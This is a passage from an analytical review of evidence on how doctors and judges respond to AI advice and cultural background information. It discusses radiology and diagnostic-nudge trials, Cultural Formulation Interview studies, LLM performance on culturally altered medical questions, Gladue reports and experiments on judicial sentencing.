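| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Agreement with GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

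The ranges show how agreement varied with whether the explanation itself was sound.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw little or no explanation agreed with wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over little or no explanation seems to come from radiologists accepting correct advice slightly more often, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it was required to give its reasoning.

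To separate the effect of format from GPT-4's accuracy, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other formats. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this excluded cases where the AI's help may have mattered most. The results for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format. It is therefore unclear whether the reasoning made it easier to tell correct advice from wrong advice than a bare diagnosis did.

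Another experiment gives little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. According to Digital Health Insights, clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 percent with LLM explanations and by 25.8 percent with a basic AI prediction alone, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians mostly resisted explanations that contradicted their own judgement.

The result for the ranked list conflicts with the FDA's earlier reasoning that a single answer may lead to more automation bias than a list of options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. But this list also put one diagnosis first, unlike an unranked list of possible explanations for the bereaved woman's voice.

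Suggesting more alternatives can also make doctors more willing to change a plan. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues presented 402 American doctors with two written cases. In one, the doctor was about to prescribe an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. 30.5 percent of doctors switched when the alert named one such drug, and 56.4 percent switched when it named two or more. Three or four alternatives had no more effect than two. In the other case, about hip pain, offering two drugs instead of one raised the share of doctors who tried a drug from 57.5 to 67.8 percent.

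An influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite, that extra options made doctors more likely to keep their existing plan. Altinger and colleagues deliberately chose cases where either decision was reasonable, so their trial measured doctors' willingness to change, not their ability to tell when a change was warranted. Some of the effect may be sensible, because a doctor who dislikes one drug may accept another. But the drugs had similar risks and benefits, so the second one probably didn't add enough information to justify such a large shift.

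### Traffic lights and other accuracy signals

Doctors could also get a signal of how far to trust each recommendation. After their earlier trial with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. About half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

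According to the trial's registration, three LLMs rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of its light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between. A recommendation could therefore get a red light even if it was probably right. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, for example, an average rating of 85 percent would produce a red light.

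The overall gain could mean that the doctors became warier of all recommendations, rather than better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. If the signals only made them warier, their scores might rise by 20 points on flawed cases and fall by 5 on sound ones. With half the cases flawed, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. If only one case in twenty were flawed, the same doctors would lose 3.75 points on average. Separate results for flawed and sound cases would help distinguish between the two explanations.

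The trial also combined the colours with the message about ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so either could have produced the gain. The message was the same for every case, so it could make doctors more cautious but could not help them tell which recommendations were wrong. The colours could help with that if they were accurate.

Planted errors may be easier for other LLMs to detect than the mistakes LLMs make themselves. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model family that produced the recommendations, and the other two may miss some of the same errors. If all three were confident in a wrong recommendation, the light would be green, and doctors might check less carefully than they would with no light. Doctors can give too much weight to the traffic light, which is itself a prompt, just as they can to the advice it rates. Researchers could measure this by showing some doctors the right colour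 and others the wrong colour for the same recommendation.

The mourning flag would probably get a green light, because its general statement is true. The psychiatrist might take the green light to mean that the models are confident this woman is simply grieving, though none of them had assessed that.

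## Cultural questions and explanations in psychiatric diagnosis

The bereaved woman knows better than any software what her mother's voice means to her. Psychiatrists have a standard set of questions for finding this out, and researchers have studied how asking them affects diagnoses. That research didn't involve AI. It shows how cultural information from the patient can affect a diagnosis, whereas a flag gives the psychiatrist a different kind of information.

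### Questions for the patient

In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association added an outline for a "cultural formulation" to its diagnostic manual, the DSM. A cultural formulation describes how a patient's background bears on diagnosis and treatment. It covers the patient's cultural identity, how the patient explains the illness, the stresses and support in the patient's life, and differences between patient and clinician. Most clinicians didn't know how to use the outline, so in 2013 the fifth edition, DSM-5, turned it into a script called the Cultural Formulation Interview.

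The interview has 16 questions about how patients understand the problem, what they think caused it, how they have coped and what help they want. In the script printed in *Cultural Formulation*, the interviewer begins by explaining that there are no right or wrong answers. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, from the European Psychiatric Association, gives the time needed as around 20 minutes.

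If the psychiatrist uses the interview, the bereaved woman might say that her aunts all heard their own mother's voice for months after the funeral and found it comforting. Or she might say that nobody in her family has heard of such a thing, and that the voice says she deserves to die. The first answer supports the mourning explanation and the second undermines it, but the flag would look the same in both cases.

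The psychiatrist still has to interpret the patient's answers and may misinterpret them. But the answers can be evidence for or against grief as the explanation, whereas the flag can only be evidence for it.

### Ten years of records from Montreal

Adeponle, Thombs and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Cultural Formulation to Resolve Uncertainty in Diagnoses of Psychosis*, reviewed the records of a cultural consultation service at the Jewish General Hospital in Montreal. Clinicians elsewhere referred patients there for help with an unclear diagnosis, a treatment plan or some other cultural question. A psychiatrist or psychologist interviewed the patient, and often the family, using an expanded version of the 1994 outline, with help from a "culture broker" who knew the patient's community and, where necessary, an interpreter. A panel of specialists then discussed the case and settled on a diagnosis.

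The study covered 323 patients. Seventy arrived with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and the service rediagnosed 34 of them (49 percent) as non-psychotic. Of the other 253 patients, the service diagnosed 12 (5 percent) with a psychotic disorder.

These percentages make the change look more lopsided than it was because the two groups differ in size. If two equally fallible teams diagnosed the same patients, equal numbers of diagnoses would on average change in each direction, but 12 patients are 17 percent of 70 and only 5 percent of 253. Still, the service changed 34 diagnoses in one direction and 12 in the other, and random disagreement is unlikely to produce that difference.

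Most of the diagnoses the service withdrew were vague. It rediagnosed 26 of the 37 patients who arrived with "psychosis not otherwise specified", a label for cases that are unclear or fit no specific disorder, but only four of the 26 who arrived with the firmer diagnosis of schizophrenia.

It also found that only two of the 34 had no psychiatric disorder. It diagnosed major depression in 13, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in seven, adjustment disorder in five and bipolar disorder in three. Four of the 13 had depression with psychotic features, which the researchers counted as non-psychotic because the DSM classes it as a mood disorder. If the bereaved woman had a psychotic depression, she could have been one of the four. The alternative to psychosis in the mourning flag is normality, but nearly all the Montreal patients counted as non-psychotic had another illness.

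Other clinicians chose which patients to refer, and they probably sent the ones whose diagnoses they doubted, so the results don't show that half of all psychosis diagnoses are wrong. Adeponle and colleagues suggest that misdiagnosis may be even more common elsewhere, because only clinicians who are alert to cultural issues refer patients to such a service. It could just as well be less common, because those clinicians had less reason to refer patients whose diagnosis was clear.

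The study also had no comparison group of patients who got a second assessment without the cultural questions. In earlier research, strict diagnostic criteria or structured interviews were enough to change many routine diagnoses. The Montreal patients' second assessment was fuller in every way, and Adeponle and colleagues can't say which part of it changed the diagnoses. Some patients may also have improved between the two diagnoses, with or without medication, though the researchers think the service took that into account.

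There was no independent standard for deciding which diagnosis was right, and the researchers acknowledge that the service's diagnoses were not necessarily better than the original ones. Following the patients for a few years would have given some indication, but the study did not do this.

The service was more likely to change a psychosis diagnosis if the patient had lived in Canada for ten years or less. The odds of a change were about six times as high for these patients, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 23. Black patients were less likely than others to have the diagnosis changed. This surprised the researchers, because several American studies have found that Black patients are more likely than similar white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Montreal's clinicians may have been more careful before diagnosing psychosis in Black patients, or may have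 referred them for other reasons. If a designer had used the American studies to decide which patients should trigger a flag, it would have targeted Black patients, whose diagnoses the Montreal service was less likely to change.

Members of the team later used transcripts of 23 case conferences about African immigrants with possible psychosis to examine how the service reached its conclusions. The clinicians first questioned whether the symptoms were psychotic, then worked out reasons for and against, and finally either confirmed psychosis or reinterpreted the symptoms. They relied heavily on typical cases and on particular patients they remembered, which the researchers saw as a source of both expertise and bias. The mourning flag would help by raising a doubt about psychosis and giving one reason for it, but the psychiatrist would have to supply the reasons for thinking the symptoms are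 psychotic.

### A randomised trial in Stockholm

Ten years later, *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022) included the comparison group that the Montreal research lacked. It covered new patients at three outpatient clinics in a part of Stockholm where about half the population comes from outside the Nordic countries. Staff drew lots to decide which patients would have the Cultural Formulation Interview as well as the usual assessment. The analysis included 134 patients with the interview and 122 without it.

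| | With the interview | Without it | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder, all patients | 33.6% | 27.9% | 1.20 (0.83 to 1.75) |
| Native Swedish speakers | 28.6% | 32.4% | 0.88 (0.53 to 1.46) |
| Other native languages | 42.1% | 26.1% | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.86) |
| More than one diagnosis, all patients | 20.1% | 23.8% | 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35) |
| Native Swedish speakers | 11.4% | 29.4% | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.82) |
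| Other native languages | 33.3% | 19.6% | 1.70 (0.85 to 3.40) |
| Still no definite diagnosis, all patients | 26.9% | 23.8% | 1.13 (0.74 to 1.73) |

The result for depression is consistent with anything from a 17 percent fall in diagnoses to a 75 percent rise. If the true rates were 33.6 and 27.9 percent, a trial would need about 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Wallin and colleagues also expected the interview to lead to more patients with multiple diagnoses overall and fewer without a definite diagnosis, but found neither.

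The opposite shifts in multiple diagnoses are harder to dismiss. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this large between the two language groups less than 1% of the time. The interview may have revealed second problems in patients who struggled to describe them in Swedish, while helping clinicians see that a native speaker's various complaints had one cause. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the researchers calculated 12 such ratios, of which only one was clearly different from 1.

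Different clinicians also assessed the two groups. Clinic managers assigned 15 to patients who had the interview and another 15 to those who didn't, trying to balance the teams by profession and experience. If one team was more inclined to record a second diagnosis in patients who spoke little Swedish, the result could look much the same even if the interview had no effect. The confidence intervals don't account for differences between clinicians, so they should be wider.

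The lottery gives less protection against bias than it seems to, because the analysis included only 256 of the 801 patients whom staff assigned by lot. It included 35 percent of those assigned to the interview and 29 percent of the rest. Nobody approached many of the others about the study. The patients who remained in each group may have differed in ways that the researchers didn't record.

Even a clear result would have shown only that the interview changed diagnoses. More diagnoses of depression among patients with other native languages could mean that clinicians found illness they would otherwise have missed, or that they diagnosed ordinary unhappiness about being poor and far from home as depression. Wallin and colleagues didn't analyse psychosis, so their trial is not evidence for or against the Montreal result.

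In one respect, though, the trial resembles decision support more closely than the Montreal service does, because the clinicians who asked the questions wrote the answers in the patient's record and somebody else made the final diagnosis, usually a psychiatrist with no training in the interview. The researchers don't know how much weight the psychiatrists gave these notes. If the psychiatrists barely read them, that would help explain the small effects. Hospital staff might also barely read a written flag.

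### What clinicians do with the answers

Clinicians who have used the interview disagree about whether it helps with diagnosis. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) reviewed ten papers on the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries. Clinicians in India, Mexico and Sweden said it sharpened their diagnoses. Dutch and Danish clinicians doubted this, although the Danes felt they understood their migrant patients much better. American clinicians favoured a few targeted questions when a diagnosis was still uncertain. Software could easily display such questions.

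Many clinicians in the review heard about patients' family duties and money worries without recognising them as cultural. Others recognised them as cultural but were unsure how to use the information. Some expected culture to matter mainly for patients from rural areas or ethnic minorities, and this seems to have affected what they followed up.

Danish clinicians were embarrassed to ask about cultural identity, because "culture" can stand in for race in Denmark and the question might make a patient feel like an outsider. Swedish clinicians worried less because they could ask everyone the same questions, immigrant or not. A flag that appears only for immigrants would also single them out, even if patients never saw it, because psychiatrists would learn to think of culture as something that only some patients have.

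The usual complaint about the Cultural Formulation Interview is that it takes too much time. According to Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug (2026), in *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, clinicians at one large Dutch organisation used it in only 13.2 percent of intakes, and their training in it was optional. It may also be harder to use with patients who have severe symptoms such as psychosis, though Svamo and colleagues cite an American study in which patients with chronic psychosis valued it. Flags take seconds to read, so a hospital could be tempted to use them instead, but they leave out the listening that takes up most of the interview's 20 minutes.

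### Written cases about patients' backgrounds

Mentioning a patient's background can change an assessment. *Effects of patient gender, ethnicity, and socioeconomic status on psychiatric assessments* (Wolgast, Wolgast and Levinsson, 2024) reports an experiment in which clinicians in Swedish adult psychiatry read written cases that were identical except for those three details. The clinicians considered "Arab Swedish" patients more dangerous, were less likely to recommend psychotherapy for them, and were more likely to report them to social services out of concern for children. The effects were generally small. A flag that names the woman's culture repeats this kind of label just as the psychiatrist is deciding, so it could activate a stereotype along with the intended thought about mourning.

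A contextual flag could omit ethnicity and mention only circumstances, such as a recent death. Evidence on how clinicians use such information comes from *Clinician Race, Situational Attributions, and Diagnoses of Mood Versus Schizophrenia Disorders* (Trierweiler, Muroff and colleagues, 2005), which used questionnaires to ask clinicians how they had diagnosed psychiatric inpatients from a poor African American community. Clinicians who were not African American were more likely to diagnose a mood disorder when they considered the patient's situation. African American clinicians considered it more often, but among them this was not associated with a particular diagnosis.

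The same flag might therefore affect some psychiatrists' diagnoses more than others'. However, the link among clinicians who weren't African American could also arise because those who already suspect depression have a reason to ask about recent losses.

In *Western Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy of Culture-Bound Syndromes*, Chung (2021) compared American psychologists' diagnoses of three written cases with the diagnosis each case was meant to depict. One case described a Korean woman with hwabyung, a syndrome of suppressed anger with sensations of heat and pressure in the chest. Another described a woman with ataque de nervios, a syndrome described among Latin Americans that includes shouting, crying and a sense of losing control. The third described generalised anxiety disorder. The psychologists first gave a diagnosis in their own words and then chose one from a list. For the hwabyung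 and ataque de nervios cases, the list included the cultural syndrome.

| | Correct in own words | Correct from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hwabyung | 2.9% | 21.4% |
| Ataque de nervios | 8.1% | 28.8% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 88.0% | 86.8% |

Naming the syndrome seems to have helped, as support theory predicts. But in the hwabyung case, the share of answers naming another East Asian syndrome also rose, from 2.9 to 8.6 percent. The list may have reminded psychologists who knew about hwabyung of the diagnosis, and given those who didn't a Korean-sounding name to pick.

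Some of the improvement may have come from the list's omission of adjustment disorder. Psychologists chose that diagnosis most often when they described the hwabyung case in their own words, and those who had chosen it had to pick something else from the list. Everyone also saw the list second, so the extra time to think may have helped. The "correct" answers are also debatable, because some scholars regard these syndromes as local forms of conditions that Western manuals already name.

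Chung's study lacks the comparison that matters for the mourning flag. The list for generalised anxiety disorder included no cultural syndromes, so Chung couldn't measure how often a list naming hwabyung would lead psychologists to diagnose it in a Korean patient who was simply anxious. Without that rate, we can't tell whether naming a cultural explanation improves clinicians' sensitivity or just makes them more willing to accept the explanation.

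Chung's study gives some reason to worry. The psychologists were asked to mark the details that had informed their diagnosis of the hwabyung case. Of the 21 who chose a cultural syndrome from the list, seven marked the patient's race, compared with one of the 49 who chose a Western diagnosis. Race is a sensible clue to a Korean syndrome, but it doesn't distinguish Korean patients who have the syndrome from those who don't. *U.S. Clinicians' Recognition and Diagnosis of Cultural Concepts of Distress* (2026), published later in *Transcultural Psychiatry*, also examines how American clinicians diagnose such conditions.

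### Which mistakes are worse

Clinicians who ignore culture may wrongly diagnose psychosis, and those who accept cultural explanations too readily may miss it. Whether the Montreal service's changes to diagnoses did more good than harm depends on the relative harm of these two mistakes and on how many of the changes were right, which nobody knows. Suppose that missing a psychotic disorder is three times as bad as wrongly diagnosing one. At least 26 of the 34 withdrawals of a psychosis diagnosis would then have to be right for the withdrawals to have done more good than harm. Among the 12 patients newly diagnosed with psychosis, three correct diagnoses would be enough to break even.

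The three-to-one ratio is invented, and the real ratio depends on what happens to the patient next. Most of the 34 left with another diagnosis, so a clinician treating them for depression or PTSD might notice if psychotic symptoms got worse. If the bereaved woman's psychiatrist decides she is mourning normally and sends her home, there may be no clinician to notice. Wrongly withdrawing a psychosis diagnosis is therefore likely to do more harm after a flag about normal grief than it would have done in Montreal.

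Fear of stereotyping can also cause neglect. Deshmukh and colleagues report that some clinicians avoided questions about culture, family support, guilt or shame because they feared seeming to stigmatise the patient. A psychiatrist who avoids the subject of guilt might never learn that the bereaved woman believes she is being punished for her mother's death.

*A qualitative analysis of the documentation of DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interviews*, a Swedish study of patients who were not native speakers, describes the interview as a way to explore culture without stereotypes because it focuses on the individual. Software could do this by displaying the same question for every bereaved patient who hears a voice, whatever their background: "How do you and your family understand it?" The prompt would make no claim about any group, but it might have little effect on diagnoses, judging by the Stockholm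 trial, in which clinicians asked 16 such questions.

### Whether a language model could write a sound flag

To write a good flag, an LLM would have to recognise when a patient's culture matters to the diagnosis and when it doesn't. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested whether LLMs can recognise when it doesn't. They added details about Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim or Southeast Asian patients to 150 multiple-choice questions based on medical licensing exams. Some versions stated the patient's identity, some added a cultural setting (such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque), and some did both. A clinician checked that the right answer stayed the same. A control version added a neutral sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification.

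Five models answered the questions. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it had to name an option without explaining it. The ranges cover the three cultural groups.

| Version of the questions | Correct answers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Original | 139 |
| Neutral sentence added | 136 |
| Cultural identity added | 135 to 137 |
| Cultural setting added | 134 to 138 |
| Both added | 128 to 131 |

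Adding one cultural detail made about as much difference as adding the neutral sentence. With two cultural details, GPT-5.2 got five to eight fewer questions right than with the neutral sentence. The other four models also did worse with both details than with the original questions, by about 3 to 7 percentage points on average. But the neutral version added only one sentence, so part of the drop may be due to the extra distraction rather than culture. A version with two neutral details would have been a better control.

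When GPT-5.2 also had to give a brief explanation, its average loss from the two details shrank from 6.2 to 2.7 points. Rezaei and Shakeri report that, for every model, more than half of the explanations that referred to culture ended in a wrong answer. That figure is hard to trust because they count 210 such wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1 with both details present, but its accuracy in that condition implies only about 56 wrong answers in total.

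Their description of the mistakes is more useful. In some cases a model assumed without evidence that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or attributed symptoms to a presumed diet or way of life, and then overlooked more important clinical details. A sentence making either assumption would look quite natural in a cultural flag.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But a model could get a perfect score by ignoring culture altogether, and such a model would never write a useful flag. A fuller test would add cases in which a cultural detail changes the right answer, and would count both missed flags and unwarranted ones.

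Rezaei and Shakeri tested the models without clinicians, so their results don't show what clinicians would do with the output. None of the Montreal, Stockholm or vignette studies gave clinicians an AI-written cultural flag. Any estimate of how such a flag would affect a psychiatrist has to combine findings about cultural information supplied by people with findings about AI advice on other subjects.

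## Cultural and personal background put before judges

Judges sometimes have a legal duty to consider culture, whereas psychiatrists can usually choose whether to ask about it. Canada and New Zealand have formal ways of putting an offender's background before the court. Research on these shows what judges do with the information, but it can't show how large an effect an AI flag would have, because the background comes from interviews and written reports.

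### How background reaches the court

Section 718.2(e) of Canada's Criminal Code, enacted in 1996, requires judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. It responds to the overrepresentation of Indigenous people, who made up 27 percent of adults in custody and 3 percent of the population in 2010–11, according to *Gladue Report Disbursement*, an evaluation by the Legal Services Society, British Columbia's legal aid provider.

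In *R v Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a sentencing judge must consider the background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person before the court, and the kinds of sentence that may suit that person's heritage. Gladue reports supply this information. Their writers interview the offender, relatives and community members and research the community's history. This work takes six to eight weeks on average, according to the Department of Justice Canada. In *R v Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court described the reports as indispensable and told lawyers to bring information about the individual offender to court in every such case. Some provinces fund specialist writers, while in others, such as Saskatchewan, probation officers include the information in ordinary pre-sentence reports.

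In Canada, Impact of Race and Culture Assessments similarly describe how racism and poverty have affected the lives of Black and other racialised offenders. The federal government began funding them in 2021. That year, in *R v Morris*, Ontario's Court of Appeal allowed judges to consider such evidence without proof that racism directly caused the crime, as long as it had some connection with the offender's own life. The court declined to apply the special rule for Indigenous people to Black offenders.

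New Zealand's equivalent is section 27 of the Sentencing Act 2002. An offender can ask the court to hear from someone about the offender's personal, family, community and cultural background and how it may relate to the offence. Lawyers came to rely on written cultural reports for this, and in 2024 Parliament stopped legal aid from paying for them. It left section 27 in place, so an offender could still buy a report or ask a relative to speak. A 2025 law capped the total sentence discount for mitigating factors at 40 percent in most cases.

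### Whether Gladue reports change sentences

The British Columbia evaluation compared 42 cases that had a Gladue report with 42 similar cases of Indigenous legal aid clients that didn't. Judges jailed 23 people in the first group and 32 in the second, and the median sentences were 18 and 45 days. By a rough calculation, the difference in jailing is borderline statistically significant. Lawyers also had to apply for the reports, and those who did may have done other things that kept their clients out of jail.

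The evaluators tried to account for such differences by comparing sentences given to the same person. They found 38 clients who had a report for one offence but not for a later one. Of the 17 who committed the same offence both times, 13 received the shorter sentence in the case with the report. But clients had longer criminal records by the later case, which usually means a heavier sentence anyway. The median sentence was 300 days both with and without a report.

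The Department of Justice reviewed 530 judgments that referred to the Gladue principles, from six years between 2000 and 2021. Judges reduced or varied the sentence because of those principles in 23 percent of the cases. About 39 percent of those sentences involved a Gladue report, compared with about 40 percent of all the cases reviewed. Judges were therefore about as likely to say the offender's background changed the sentence whether or not they had a report.

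The reports may still have made a difference, because the cases with and without them were not alike. In Ontario, people can generally request a full report only if the prosecution seeks a jail term of more than 90 or 120 days, so reports go to offenders who already face longer sentences. Some regions have no trained writer. Some offenders don't want to revisit painful events in public, and in seven of the reviewed cases offenders or their lawyers turned down a report because waiting for it would have meant more time in custody. Judges without a Gladue report may also have received much the same information from a probation officer or defence lawyer, though some judges complained that these substitutes contained very little.

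A randomised trial would remove these differences, but a court could hardly withhold legally required information from half of its Indigenous defendants. It could more easily compare two ways of presenting that information.

The review also describes what judges did when they had only general knowledge of an offender's group. Canadian courts can take "judicial notice" of the harm that colonialism did to Indigenous peoples, which means accepting it as fact without requiring evidence. In some cases judges noted that the offender was Indigenous and took judicial notice of this history, but did not consider how it applied to that offender. The averted-gaze flag could encourage the same habit.

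Gladue reports avoid this problem because they concern one person. Clients in British Columbia said they told the writers things they would never have told a probation officer. The closeness that made this possible also worried some judges and lawyers, who complained about unverified information and writers who seemed to be arguing for the offender. Some courts were wary of writers who called offenders "clients".

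### A card that asks judges about their assumptions

An American study comes closer to testing a cultural flag. The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ) developed a "benchcard" for the first hearing in a child-protection case, where a judge decides whether a child the authorities have removed can go home. One part of the card lists questions for judges to ask themselves about their own thinking, such as "What is my understanding of this family's unique culture and circumstances?" Another lists questions to ask in court, including what is preventing the child from returning home that day. The card contains no claims about any group, so it resembles a question prompt more than a flag, and cultural questions are only part of it.

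Researchers randomly assigned judges in Los Angeles, Omaha and Portland, Oregon, to work with or without the card, according to NCJFCJ's *Right from the Start* (2011). Youth Today reports that there were 20 judges, ten in each group. All of them took part in training on racial bias, so the comparison tests only what the card added to that training.

The card led judges to cover more topics in hearings. Judges who used it covered 69 percent of the topics that the programme emphasised, including cultural and language issues, compared with 37 percent for the other judges. For topics from the council's general guidelines, the figures were 90 and 32 percent.

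It is much less clear whether the card changed where children lived. PR Newswire's *Study Finds New Guidelines Help Judges Better Serve Abused and Neglected Children* announced that 45 percent more children could return to their parents or live with relatives when judges used the card. But for placements, the 2011 study compared the same judges' decisions before and after they received the card, so it lost the advantage of random assignment. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the bias training or the child-protection agency's policy, could have produced the increase.

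Gonzalez and Summers (2014) provide the missing comparison in *Assessing the Long-Term Effects of Courts Catalyzing Change Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, a follow-up covering 405 cases from Los Angeles and Portland.

| Placement at the first hearing | Before the study | Judges without the card | Judges with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a parent | 19.9% | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| In foster care with non-relatives | 62.9% | 44.6% | 46.4% |

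Foster care with strangers fell as sharply among judges without the card as among judges with it. Gonzalez and Summers still conclude that the card appears to reduce such placements early in a case, but the results from their control group don't support this. Judges with the card sent more children to a parent, but a rough calculation shows the difference could be due to chance. If it was real, the extra placements with a parent seem to have mostly replaced placements with relatives, since the share of children in foster care was no lower.

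The study had 80 cases in one group and 89 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real effect, even if the card raised or lowered foster placements by about 15 percentage points. The card may also have affected cases before judges who had never seen it, because once some judges began asking its questions, lawyers and social workers started preparing answers for every courtroom. The same thing could happen with software if lawyers learned which flags judges were likely to see.

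By the six-month review, placements in the two groups were nearly identical. Some judges with the card had skipped questions or had not used it at every hearing, and the card was meant only for the first hearing.

Among closed cases, the authorities later filed a new abuse or neglect petition in 10 of those heard by judges with the card (16 percent) and 3 of the others (5 percent). Gonzalez and Summers found this difference statistically significant, but they tested eight outcomes and didn't adjust for differences between individual judges. With so few judges, one who took more risks than the rest could account for much of the difference.

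The card could also plausibly have caused the extra petitions by encouraging judges to send children home. New petitions followed in 20 percent of cases where the judge sent the child home to the accused parent at the first hearing, and in 7 percent of the others. Asking what is preventing a child from going home today implies that going home is the normal outcome. This has a legal basis, because judges in these hearings must decide whether the agency made reasonable efforts to keep the family together. But a question can favour one answer as much as a statement can, and Gonzalez and Summers suggest pairing the card with a guide to child safety.

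The programme's main purpose was to reduce racial disparities, but there is little evidence that it did. Before the study, African American children were significantly more likely than others to be in foster care by the time of the hearing on their permanent home. Afterwards, the difference was no longer significant. But the later sample was smaller, which makes any difference harder to detect, and it combined judges who had the card with judges who didn't.

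### When one fact means both less blame and more risk

Suppose a judge learns that a burglar grew up with a violent, alcoholic father and left school at twelve. The judge may blame him less, because he had fewer chances than most people to turn out differently. The judge may also think he is more likely to offend again, because the same childhood left him with a drinking problem and no qualifications. Both conclusions can be reasonable, but the first supports a shorter sentence and the second a longer one.

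In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) tested whether an explanation of this kind would lead judges to give a longer or shorter sentence. They asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence a man in a written case based on a real one. The man had been diagnosed with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves a lack of empathy and remorse. Some judges also read expert testimony that his psychopathy had a biological cause.

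The biological explanation reduced the average sentence from 13.93 to 12.83 years, or about 8 percent, and raised the share of judges who listed any mitigating factors from 29.7 to 47.8 percent. But 86.7 percent of all the judges listed aggravating factors, so many evidently saw reasons for both a longer and a shorter sentence. Judges who read the explanation also rated the psychopathy as less aggravating. On average, the diagnosis counted against the man and the explanation helped him, but such an explanation can still alarm some judges, for instance by making the condition seem permanent.

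Sentence length alone can hide these opposing effects. According to *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019), researchers may have struggled to find them because they often relied on a single measure that mixed different motives for punishment. Suppose two judges would each have given the burglar 36 months. After reading about his childhood, one thinks mainly about blame and takes off six months, while the other thinks mainly about risk and adds six. The average is still 36 months, so a study of averages would find no effect, even though the two sentences now differ by a year.

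Researchers could separate the two effects by asking judges to rate blame and danger as well as choose a sentence. A court can also try to separate them in written reports. In 2021, Saskatchewan moved risk scores from the main text of its pre-sentence reports to an appendix, and in the same revision it made the coverage of Gladue factors more thorough.

The seriousness of the crime also affects how judges use background. The Department of Justice review found that many judges limited or set aside the Gladue principles in serious cases and dangerous offender hearings, even when they had evidence of abuse or alcoholism relevant to the crime. Some relied on a paragraph of the original Gladue judgment, a use other courts have since rejected. So a contextual flag might help someone who stole a car but do little for someone who committed a violent assault, even if both had the same childhood.

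### Judges and a sympathetic defendant

Background can also influence a decision when the law gives it no role. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. A military leader had supported troops who went on to commit atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

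The researchers randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that favoured the defendant and others received one that favoured the prosecution. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction more often than Horvat's, and the rates differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

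None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, which discussed precedent, the statute and occasionally policy. This is a problem for any study that relies on what judges write, including the Canadian review of 530 judgments. A judge can write that an offender's background changed the sentence when it didn't, or leave it out when it did. If a flag about averted gaze influenced a judge, the written reasons might not mention it.

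The experiment was small, with 31 judges in the final count. Posner and Saran (2026) reanalysed the data in *Judge AI* and estimated that judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8 to 61 points. Three judges also voted to overturn a conviction while giving reasons for upholding it. Because one defendant was a Croat and the other a Serb, some judges may have been responding to stereotypes about nationality rather than to remorse.

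Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran a larger, preregistered experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, perhaps because feelings about a driver are weaker than feelings about a man accused of war crimes. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of research on judges by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), concludes that judges do sometimes rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants. Sympathy therefore seems to affect some rulings, but the war-crimes result is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

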